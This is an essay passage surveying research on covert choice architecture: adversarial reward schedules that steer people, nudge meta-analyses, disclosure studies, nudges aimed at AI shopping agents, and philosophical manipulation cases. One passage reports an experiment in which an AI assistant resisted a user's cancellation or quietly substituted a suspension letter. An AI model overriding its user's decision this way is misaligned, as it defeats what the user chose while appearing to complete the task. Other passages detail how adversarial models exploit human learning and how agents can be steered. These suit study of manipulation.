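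2. **Practising on the network.** They trained a second program, the adversary, to place rewards so that the simulated person would choose the target as often as possible. It had to place 25 rewards on each option, as in the competition. Training needs a very large number of sessions, which would have been impractical with real people.
3. **Steering strangers.** The adversary then set the rewards for 157 new participants. The first network followed each person's clicks and kept the adversary informed of their likely state of mind.

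The new participants chose the target 70 percent of the time. The architect used only a record of other people's behaviour and the current participant's clicks, so a ban on reading minds would not have hindered it.

In simulations, the adversary used tactics much like those of RaCaS. It rewarded the target steadily at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without putting the simulated person off. Once they had settled on the target, it used up the other option's rewards where they wouldn't see them. If they strayed, it briefly increased the target's rewards to bring them back. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try elsewhere, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

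The adversary's success depended on having a model of the right kind of learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained on human data against a Q-learner, it got only 55.2 percent. An adversary trained on Q-learners got 58.1 percent against the simulated humans. Even with the right model, the adversary did worse against real people (70 percent) than against the simulation (76.4 percent). The new participants may have differed from the original 484. The adversary may also have created situations that the original data didn't cover, so that the network had to extrapolate. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the network on new results, which they expect will often converge on the intended behaviour. An architect who dealt with Ruth for ten years could likewise keep updating a model of her.

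The results with human participants compare as follows:

| | Based on a psychological principle | Based on a model of choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Same schedule for everyone** | About 64% | About 65% |
| **Schedule adapts to the person** | 69.8% (RaCaS) | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |

Adapting to the person adds about five percentage points, while using a model in place of a principle adds one at most. The comparison is rough, because Dezfouli and colleagues ran their experiment separately from the competition, but it is relevant to Pettit's demand that whoever holds power treat like cases alike. In this task, requiring designers to use one schedule for everybody would have reduced their influence by only about a quarter, counting influence as the amount above the 50 percent expected by chance. The rule might help Ruth more, because people differ much more in the careers they want than in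 how they choose between two meaningless options.

### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same method on two other tasks. In the first, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The signal to press appeared on 90 percent of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause mistakes. It had no information about the person doing the task.

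A network trained on 770 people had learned that people were more likely to press by mistake late in the session, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes toward the end. It avoided bunching them all together, which would have made people more cautious. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, nearly a quarter more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 errors or more.

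The second task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The adversary played the trustee, after training on a network that had learned from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random.

Dezfouli and colleagues gave one version of the adversary the goal of earning as much as possible. It began by repaying generously, especially to cautious investors, then cut its repayments sharply once they trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had. It told them nothing false, but its early repayments gave them good reason to expect more than they got.

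Another version, the fair adversary, was meant to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. An investor who sends 10 units keeps 10, and the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns a third of that, both end the round with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee will be behind even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore had to get people to invest more, and it too started with generous repayments. The 155 people who faced it increased their investments over the rounds, and the final gap in earnings was smaller than with the random trustee or the greedy adversary.

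Dezfouli and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can serve cooperative ends. The investors could gain from it, since sending all 20 units and splitting the proceeds equally would leave each player with 30. But the fair adversary is also a small, working example of the well-meaning architect, because the investors hadn't chosen equality as the goal. The program reached it by using a model of how people respond to repayments, just as the greedy version did to exploit them.

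### From a hundred clicks to a career

A reward in the competition was worth one cent, on top of a fee of 40 cents. The participants who explored most gained only about three cents more than the rest, so anyone who suspected a trick had little reason to investigate. The participants also had no prior preference between the two options. Ruth would rather teach than work in a hospital, so a schedule that sways people without a preference may not sway her.

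A session of 100 clicks takes minutes, so these experiments can't show what would happen to Ruth over ten years. She could compare experiences with friends or get bored with a pattern she once liked, or her habits could become so fixed that she stopped looking for anything else. The participants also couldn't search for a third option, whereas Ruth might look for a pottery class.

The task limited the designers in other ways that don't apply to Ruth's architect, who doesn't have to make teaching pay as well as the hospital and has far more than a few minutes of clicks to learn from. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who chose several of their program's settings arbitrarily, think 69.8 percent is a lower bound on what such a program could achieve in this task. They also expect it might do less well outside the laboratory.

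About 30 percent of choices still went the other way. That would hardly protect Ruth over her hundred small career choices, since an independent 70 percent chance on each would make a majority for the architect practically certain. However, this assumes that she is as easy to steer as the average participant, and some participants hardly followed the target at all. For a decision she makes only once, such as which job to take first, the architect would have about a 30 percent chance of failing, whereas an architect who knew her ranking and could write the menu would not fail.

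### Predicting who will follow

Both an architect and a regulator would want to know in advance which people are easy to steer. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find out in *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They modelled behaviour in the two-option task and the space-bar task with a network of four units, compared with ten in the network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on the two-option task. The four-unit network is small enough for a researcher to see how it works.

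George and colleagues look for fixed points, the places where a preference settles if the same thing keeps happening. For someone who keeps choosing one option and getting no reward, the fixed point was −0.24 in log-odds under ordinary schedules and +1.11 under an adversary's schedule. If those are the log-odds of choosing the same option again, the probability rose from 44 to 75 percent. In a second abstract, George and colleagues report that people's responses to getting a reward did not change significantly. The adversary seems to work mainly by changing how people respond to getting no reward. That fits the tactics of RaCaS, in which an unrewarded choice is just a step toward the next reward.

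They also found that a person's fixed point under ordinary conditions predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 percent of people resisted, and these people had been close to indifferent at the start. Part of the correlation may be automatic if susceptibility means the distance someone moved from their starting point, because people who start low have more room to rise, and those who score low by chance will usually score higher the next time. The fitted slope was −0.86. A slope of −1 would mean that where people ended up was unrelated to where they started.

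The same measurement can be used to test for hidden steering. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. No one could tell from Ruth's diary whether someone had arranged her walks, but an auditor with thousands of records could at least see whether her responses had become unusual.

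But the auditor needs the records, which the company under suspicion may hold, and a comparison group that nobody is steering. The test could also flag innocent surroundings. An angler, for example, learns to sit through many hours without a catch, and might look to the auditor like someone under an adversary's influence. An architect could also use the test on Ruth before sending the first letter, to find out whether rewards alone would be enough.

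## Measured effects of defaults, disclosure and curated options

Choosing between two meaningless buttons for a cent is very different from choosing a pension or a job. Researchers have run thousands of trials of choice architecture in ordinary life and still disagree about whether most of it works. If ordinary nudges have no effect, Ruth's architect can't shape her career by combining many of them.

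### The disputed average

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by how much individuals within a group vary. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about 67 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect.

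Such averages come out too high when failed trials stay unpublished. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so when failures are missing, the published effects are bigger in small studies than in big ones. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern but judged the bias moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages many statistical models of publication bias and gives the most weight to those that best predict the data.

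| Kind of nudge | Average effect (d) before correction | After correction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Arranging the options, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Helping with self-control | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

The paper's title is stronger than some of its results. For nudges that give information, the data were 34 times as likely if the average effect is zero as if it isn't. But for all nudges together, and for those that arrange the options, the data fitted both possibilities about equally well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of a real effect.

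Government trials avoid much of this problem because researchers can also obtain the trials that failed. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Only 16 of the 126 had appeared as academic papers. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in a comparison group of trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, from roughly 17.5 to 18.9 percent. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

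A single doubtful study also raises the academic average from 6.4 to 8.7 percentage points. In that study, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as regular ones supposedly tripled the organic share, from 25 to 76 percent. But according to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the experimenters hadn't assigned shoppers to the groups at random.

The choice of average makes a big difference in Ruth's case. A hundred pushes of ten percentage points gave the architect a 97 percent chance of getting her into hospital management, compared with 46 percent without them. Pushes of 8.7 points would give 95 percent, but pushes of 1.4 points would give only 57 percent. With 1.4-point pushes, the architect would need about 4,500 choices to reach 97 percent, or slightly more than one a day for ten years. A government office could not arrange that many for one citizen, but someone who controlled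 all of her surroundings might.

Later reviews haven't supported the large average. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, though the evidence that it exceeds zero was very strong. The review also includes financial incentives and "boosts", which teach people to decide better, so nudges may not account for all of the effect. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses of nudging with about 30 million participants. That synthesis found a corrected average statistically indistinguishable from zero. It could not establish the settings in which nudges work, partly because most of the 14 meta-analyses were of poor quality.

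### Why some defaults are still powerful

The average effect of nudges can be near zero even if a few are very strong. If one nudge in 26 raised take-up by 37 percentage points and the other 25 did nothing, the average would be 1.4 points. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) calls the chance that all nudges have the same effect "nil", so a pooled average can't give the effect of any particular nudge.

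Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the Mertens data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. But the individual effects varied widely. Assuming severe publication bias, 95 percent of them would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If they followed a bell curve, about a fifth would be above 0.5, and 44 percent would move people away from the intended choice. Uneven publication bias may itself account for some of this spread. Szaszi and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, "with a few exceptions", and give defaults as an example.

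DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of the comparison that produced the nudge units' 1.4 points. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but that estimate is based on only 14 effects and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

Pensions are the best-known example of defaults changing behaviour. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites Madrian and Shea's 2001 finding that automatic enrolment raised participation among new American employees from 49 to 86 percent. It also cites Danish research in which automatic contributions increased saving far more than tax subsidies, which produced one extra cent of saving for each dollar the government spent.

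People who join a plan don't necessarily retire with more money, though. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied later outcomes in nine American workplace plans. Employees often changed jobs, and many withdrew their savings when they left. After accounting for this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. An employer's influence ends when the employee leaves, but Ruth's architect could also set the default at her next job and make withdrawals slow.

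*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are deciding quickly or deliberately. That favours an architect who works with Ruth's tastes. None of these averages covers the curated menu, which works with her tastes more directly than any nudge does.

### Telling people about the nudge

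Luc Bovens, whose standard for transparency Schmidt adopted, assumed that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, telling people about a nudge would protect them by making it less effective.

Robin Cuypers describes an experiment on disclosing nudges in the Behavioural Public Policy Blog's *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (2026). Each of 1,916 people chose a dish from a restaurant menu, with a chance of winning a voucher for it. One group saw a plain menu. Everyone else saw a menu with the sustainable dishes in a separate frame, with sustainability scores and the label "chef's choice". Some of them got no explanation. Others read one of four messages: that the menu used behavioural insights to influence them, what the purpose was, how the technique worked, or all three.

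The nudge led more people to choose a sustainable dish and made them feel slightly less autonomous. None of the four messages significantly changed either result.

The supplement to *Unpacking transparency in nudging*, by Cuypers and colleagues, breaks the feeling of autonomy into parts. Scores for pressure, manipulation and annoyance, where higher means feeling freer, averaged 4.09 out of 5 with the plain menu and 3.90 with the nudge. Scores for whether the choice matched people's goals and expressed who they were averaged 3.60 in both groups. People noticed some pressure from the nudged menu but regarded the dish as no less their own. If the same holds for careers, Ruth could resent the seating plans and still sincerely say that hospital management suits her.

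A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that disclosure has no effect. Cuypers and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 7.6 percentage points in people's choices only for the message explaining how the nudge worked. That message may also have helped some people feel freer. In a smaller sample of 1,059, apparently limited to participants who had noticed the nudge and the message, those who read the explanation scored 0.17 points higher on autonomy than those who got the nudge without one. But people who read such notices carefully may differ from those who don't. Even in this attentive sample, the nudge worked, raising the share who chose a sustainable dish from 33 to 45 percent.

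Earlier experiments rarely found that transparency made a nudge less effective. Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, counted 33 cases in which it made a nudge more effective, 52 in which it made no difference and two in which it made the nudge less effective. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues (2021), however, disclosure reduced the share of participants who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 percent.

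*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 on a scale close to Cohen's d. This advantage is doubtful because it disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge, and estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from −0.09 to 0.40, depending on the method. Some of the disclosure messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which gave them a separate reason to comply. Disclosure had no clear effect on how people perceived the nudge or whoever was behind it.

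These studies are mostly about online defaults with little at stake. Defaults account for 88 percent of the comparisons that Bruns and colleagues found. Only two comparisons came from real settings, and disclosure made almost no difference in them. Publicity as a moral safeguard may therefore let people know about steering without reducing it.

### Software that decides what people see

AI systems now arrange some of the options that shoppers see. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes assistance, in which an AI system selects options and the consumer picks one, from delegation, in which the system picks the product and the consumer only approves the purchase. Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research are assistants, while Alexa for Shopping has begun to fill carts and make routine purchases. Amazon's Shop Direct lists more than 100 million products from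 over 400,000 outside merchants, which is more than anyone can look through, so some system has to produce a short list.

Ranking alone can change how people feel. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of the social network X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved them up or down each person's feed. This shifted people's feelings toward the other party by slightly more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, a small change, but the experiment was short and the software only reordered existing posts. By Critch's measure, the reordering changed people's inner state without crossing their boundary.

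An assistant can also limit people's options by what it gives them. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, gave 360 participants the same history with an AI assistant and the same current instruction, to write a cancellation letter. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task. When it produced a letter that only suspended the arrangement, nearly as many people sent a letter as when it didn't interfere, and 75 percent sent the suspension. Eleven of them still said at the end they wanted to cancel.

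Most of the people who sent the substitute had therefore stopped insisting on cancellation. They may have thought suspension was sensible, or just accepted the letter in front of them, which worked much like a default. Yang distinguishes completing a task from carrying out the user's decision, and a company that counted only completed tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong. Neither this experiment nor the one on X tested a shortened list of jobs or products, so they provide little evidence of how well people would notice a missing option.

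### Nudging the agent instead of the person

When people delegate a choice, whoever wants to influence it can work on the AI agent. Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudge" for a change in how options appear that influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably harder for humans. They looked for such changes in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, in three steps:

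1. **Getting decisions.** They had the language model GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass on each listing.
2. **Predicting them.** They trained another model to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement, in bits, is how much usable information the text holds about what an agent will do. Since they balanced the two decisions, the most it could be was 1 bit.
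3. **Comparing periods.** Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits. Later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40 percent of the largest possible rise.

Sellers' use of AI to write listings doesn't fully explain the increase. When Frey and Ethayarajh had a model reword the older listings, the figure rose by only 0.019 bits. The figure didn't change in drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, or in categories such as art, where buyers dislike signs of AI. It fell after its first jump, then rose again once ChatGPT could search live listings in late 2024. Human volunteers found the newer listings no more informative about their own choices, and the difference of −0.015 bits could easily be due to chance.

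This is good evidence that AI agents' surroundings are changing, but weaker evidence that anyone is steering the agents. More usable information makes an agent's decision easier to predict, whether it buys or rejects the product. Sellers may simply be copying successful competitors. The data are also observational, so something other than ChatGPT could have caused the change. Among newer listings that the model would select, an extra bit of usable information was associated with 15.5 percent more customer reviews after controlling for the seller and the listing's age, which suggests that sellers have something to gain from providing it.

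*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of steering, in which 3,600 agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shopped at a simulated online grocery. Each agent bought six items, choosing between two products each time, for 21,600 choices in all. One version of the shop preselected a product, and another labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so agents that ignored the steering would choose that product half the time.

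| | Reasoning switched off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **No nudge** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **Preselected product** | 92% | 86% |
| **"Highest customer satisfaction"** | 96% | 98% |

The default moved agents without reasoning by 42 percentage points, slightly more than automatic enrolment moved new employees. Reward schedules, by comparison, got people to choose the target about 70 percent of the time. The agents responded more strongly than the human shoppers did in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted. Social cues are much less reliable with people. A 2025 meta-analysis of 89 studies, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, found no effect on health behaviour after correcting for publication bias.

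More reasoning weakened one nudge and strengthened the other. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, which is chance level. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share following the satisfaction label from 91 to 99 percent. Like Parmer's satisficing shoppers, an agent that thinks carefully about the evidence is easier to steer for someone who controls that evidence.

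These percentages probably exaggerate how easily a shop could lead agents away from what a user wants. The agent's only instruction was to select its preferred products for a meal with friends, with no tastes or budget to follow. A satisfaction rating is a good reason to choose between two similar cartons of milk. An agent that knew Ruth couldn't stand oat milk might well ignore both nudges.

### Which side of the boundary the agent is on

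Suppose Ruth asks an agent to buy coffee beans, and a shop's preselected option determines which ones it buys. If the agent is part of her surroundings, nothing has crossed her boundary, because the beans reach her in a parcel she can see and open. If the agent is part of her, its settings belong to her inner state and the shop's page is one of her perceptions. The preselected option then enters through perception, so infiltration is still zero. Widening the boundary to include the agent therefore doesn't protect her from the shop.

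Whether the boundary includes the agent affects what the agent's provider may do. If the provider alters the agent to favour brands that pay a commission, this is another piece of choice architecture when the agent is outside the boundary, but when it is inside, the provider has changed part of Ruth's inner state without going through her perceptions, much as a sedative would. The wider boundary would also make every routine software update a crossing, so providers would need her consent, which she would probably give by default, by leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged.

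Yang's substituted letter gives the opposite result. If the assistant is outside Ruth's boundary and she sends the letter unread, something in her environment has determined her action without passing through her perceptions, which is infiltration by Critch's definition. If she reads it first, the change reaches her through her perceptions. But if the assistant counts as part of her, there is no crossing in either case, because one part of her has overruled another. Extending her boundary to include the assistant would therefore rule out tampering by the provider, but it would also mean that the assistant doesn't violate her boundary when it disobeys her.

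Delegating a choice to an agent makes steering harder for the person to see. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warn that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the important events happened earlier, such as while the agent was retrieving information. Ruth could have kept a diary of her walks, but she never sees the pages on which the agent based its choices. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that shops attach machine-readable tags to preselected options and popularity labels, so that agents can discount them. An agent could learn from an honest tag that the shop had chosen the default, but if it compared only the products on the page, it would still not know which ones the shop had left out.

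## Whether a life arranged by a perfect predictor is still the person's own

Even without an architect, Ruth's career would have depended on things she never chose, such as her talents, her upbringing and which employers were hiring. If a life shaped by chance events can be a person's own, it isn't obvious why it should stop being hers when somebody plans those events. Philosophers have tested this with imaginary planners who never make mistakes, and theologians have argued about it since the sixteenth century with God as the planner.

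### Diana and Ernie

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, and works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man whose action will bring the event about. She assembles the zygote inside a woman and does nothing more. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, well informed and self-controlled. Thirty years later he considers the action, decides that it is best and does it.

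Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines the argument that Mele builds on this case:

1. Given how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes the origin of Ernie's zygote from the origin of a normal one in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

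Philosophers who accept the conclusion are incompatibilists, and those who think free will can exist in a deterministic universe are compatibilists. Mele is undecided because he is unsure about the first premise. He supports the second premise by imagining another universe in which the same atoms come together in Mary by ordinary conception. This Ernie does exactly what the first one did. Neither controlled the laws of nature, the state of the world or what caused his zygote, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be free.

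Diana designs Ernie to suit his surroundings, whereas Ruth's architect starts with a person and fits the surroundings to them. Both rely on knowing what a particular person will do in particular circumstances. Diana doesn't cross Ernie's boundary either, since he doesn't exist when she acts. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert non-constraining control" for arranging things so that people want and do only what the controller has planned. As Murray and Lombrozo (2017) note, Kane's example is the citizens of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community that shapes its members' behaviour.

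### The same story from the other end

In *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), John Martin Fischer imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails and whose son Ernie performs the act thirty years later. Fischer is inclined to hold Ernie responsible, and thinks the failed contraception obviously has no bearing on his responsibility. He then supposes that the couple wanted a baby, then that they wanted a particular kind of baby, and then that they believed conceiving at that exact moment would lead to the act and intended it to. None of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility, so Fischer doubts that replacing the couple with Diana would affect it either.

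The premise that the cases don't differ can therefore support either verdict, depending on where the reader starts. Fischer calls this a stalemate. He claims that Diana's story gives little reason to deny that Ernie is responsible, but he doesn't claim to have proved that Ernie is.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes four cases from Derk Pereboom in which Professor Plum commits the same selfish murder. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. In the second, they programme him in advance. In the third, he grows up in a society that makes him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to his responsibility. Michael McKenna thinks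 an open-minded person should be undecided about the fourth case, and argues that they should therefore be undecided about the first too.

The third case is the closest to Ruth's because the influence comes through the person's surroundings. It is also the most ordinary, since many people grew up in communities that taught them to be selfish. Others still hold them responsible as adults, though perhaps less than they otherwise would.

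Fischer's series of small changes has a gap, though. John and Mary's beliefs and intentions become more specific at each step, but they never gain Diana's ability to compare possible children and choose the one who will do what they want. If a different zygote had been needed, Diana would have made that one instead, while John and Mary would have been wrong about what their child would do.

### When the planner would have planned around you

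Several philosophers think it matters whether a person's life was shaped by someone else or by chance. Gideon Yaffe compares a prisoner whose jailer raises him to be docile with a man isolated in the same way by misfortune. If the prisoner began to think for himself, the jailer would make him docile again, but nothing would correct the other man. Yaffe concludes that manipulated people have fewer possible lives open to them.

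De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, object that Ernie would seem no freer if Diana died as soon as she had made the zygote. But they also suggest a repair, which is that a planner as capable as Diana makes her corrections in advance, by rejecting any design that would stray from her plan.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered a more precise test in 2017. On their view, the source of an action is the earlier cause that predicts it most reliably when that cause and the background conditions vary. Suppose Ernie decides to steal some money, but then he gets a message saying that his sister has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the theft. Diana would have foreseen the message and made a different zygote that would still lead to the theft, so her decision predicts the theft better than his does.

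If Ruth sees all five evening courses and her ranking of them is random, she takes bookkeeping one time in five. An architect who wants her to take it, and can print a brochure listing only two courses, succeeds four times in five, failing only when bookkeeping is her least favourite. Changing her ranking therefore usually doesn't change which course she takes, but changing the architect's target usually does. By this test, the source of her choice lies mostly outside her.

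De Marco and Cyr doubt that a planner's intentions can explain why a manipulated person loses responsibility. In another of Mele's cases, psychologists replace the values of a kind woman, Sally, with a murderer's while she sleeps, and she kills her neighbour. If a freak electromagnetic storm had the same effect on a woman called Natalie, she would seem no more responsible than Sally, although nobody planned the change. And if Sally also killed a witness whom the psychologists hadn't foreseen, she would seem no more responsible for the second killing than for the first.

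These examples show that people can lose responsibility without being part of anyone's plan. They don't show that a plan makes no difference when a person's values have developed normally, as Ruth's had by the age of twenty-five. For such cases, a more damaging example is that of Carl, whose friend suggests a chocolate bar because Carl has been irritable. Robyn Repko Waller holds that people deserve less blame or praise for an act if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. Carl's friend did both, so Carl's responsibility should be reduced too. The reduction may be tiny, but De Marco and Cyr find nothing in Waller's principle to explain why it should be much larger for Ernie. To explain what the architect does to Ruth, we have to measure how much of the outcome the planner controls, as Deery and Nahmias try to do.

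Kearns objects to Mele's argument because Diana's planning may be what makes Ernie unfree. If it is, then ordinary people, who have no Diana, differ from him in a relevant way, and the second premise is false. If determinism alone makes him unfree, the first premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Kearns also describes an Ernie in a universe that is not deterministic, where every few seconds there is a small chance that he will be incapacitated. This never happens, and he carries out Diana's whole plan. Anyone who still thinks this Ernie is unfree must have a reason other than determinism, most obviously Diana's planning.

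### Whether anyone could be Diana

Nobody could be a perfect predictor in a universe with laws like ours. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), point out that information can't travel faster than light. They imagine a line of 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall and is set up to trip a switch at the end. As the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare when the dominoes started falling. To be certain what Ernie will do in thirty years, Diana would need to know what is happening now everywhere within thirty light years.

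This limit is a problem for Mele's argument, which depends on certainty, but it matters much less for Ruth's architect. An architect who can revise the seating plan every evening only needs to notice when something has gone wrong and correct it, not foresee ten years. De Marco and Cyr make the related point, against Deery and Nahmias, that people often carry out long-term intentions, and control others, without predicting perfectly.

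### God as choice architect

The theological version allows perfect prediction without determinism. Libertarians about free will hold that earlier causes can't determine a free act. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to reconcile this freedom with a God who controls everything that happens. According to Molinism, God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, for instance that Eve would sin if a serpent tempted her. Molina called this middle knowledge and held that God uses it to decide whom to create and which circumstances to put them in.

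Adams (1991) remarks that someone who knew how everyone would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become "emperor of the world" without being omnipotent. Even so, God can't get a person to freely do just anything. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, calls the facts about what people would do "the hand that God was dealt". If Eve would freely resist every temptation, for example, no plan can include her freely giving in.

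Thomas Flint, one of Molinism's main defenders, bases his case for human freedom on the claim that God doesn't decide what people would freely do. As a result, he writes, "our actions remain genuinely free, not the robotic effects of divine causal determination". He also holds that Eve could have refused the serpent. If she had, it would have been false that she would sin when tempted, so God would never have known it or planned around it.

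Dean Zimmerman objects that if God adjusts people's circumstances to get the free acts he wants, he is manipulating them. Molinists have to allow that God might be able to get every possible free act from every possible person this way. Zimmerman thinks being free partly means not being under someone else's complete control, though he admits he can't prove it. Flint replies that without a proof, undecided people have no reason to agree.

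Bergmann adds an example from Luke's Gospel that Zimmerman himself discusses. Jesus tells his disciples what to say to the owner of a donkey, apparently knowing that the man will then give it up. Zimmerman agrees that if people under God's complete control aren't free, the owner isn't either. Bergmann thinks the owner is free, so he concludes that the others are too. As with John and Mary, the conclusion depends on the starting point.

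Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), *Molinism*, relies less on intuitions about control and argues from a diagram of what explains what. The fact that Eve would sin if tempted helps to explain God's decision to create her. That decision leads to her being in the garden with the serpent, and together with the original fact it guarantees that she sins. Facts that come before everything Eve does therefore fully explain both her sin and everything she does that influences it, so libertarians shouldn't call such an act free. If Eve's choice explained the original fact instead, it would also help to explain her creation, which made the choice possible, and the explanation would be circular. A Molinist can still deny that facts which guarantee an act in advance must explain it, but would then have to say why the guarantee holds.

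Bergmann also defends God's conduct. The word "manipulation" suggests harm or disrespect, but parents sometimes rightly influence their children in this way. Even loving parents can go too far, but he argues that a creator may exercise more control than a parent, and that a perfect being would never let that control become disrespectful. Neither reason applies to Ruth's architect, who didn't create her and isn't known to be perfect, so the architect is more like the parent who goes too far.

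### Rules that don't adjust to anyone

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, considers how a much greater mind could help people without taking over their lives. He begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had thought this was mere reverence for the past, until he learned that it also makes the law predictable, so that people can plan around it.

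Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that foresees that someone will earn $999,750. It wants them to have at least a million, so it gives them $250. They appear to have earned 99.975 percent of the money themselves, although the AI would have given them the whole million if it had foreseen them doing nothing. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that helps far more but controls the result less. It gives them a million dollars however much they earn, so they end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar they earned has made them a dollar richer.

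Whether their work made a difference in the first case depends on whether we imagine changing only what they did or the kind of person they were. If they had taken the $250 and then done nothing, they would have had only $250, but if they had been the kind of person who does nothing, they would have had a million. In the same way, Ruth could have picked the law firm from her three letters, but if she had been the kind of person who would pick it, she would have received different letters.

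Yudkowsky's case for leaving people to steer their own lives can be set out as follows:

1. People steer their lives only if what happens to them depends on how they choose, including the choices that a predictor foresees.
2. A mind that picks an outcome for someone and adjusts events to their foreseen choices removes this dependence.
3. People want to steer their lives in fact, and not merely to believe that they do.
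4. Stable, understandable rules that don't adapt to individuals preserve the dependence.
5. So a much greater mind should improve the general rules people live under and otherwise leave events alone.

Gravity is his model of such a rule. People know that it has no exceptions, so rather than pray for one, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly.

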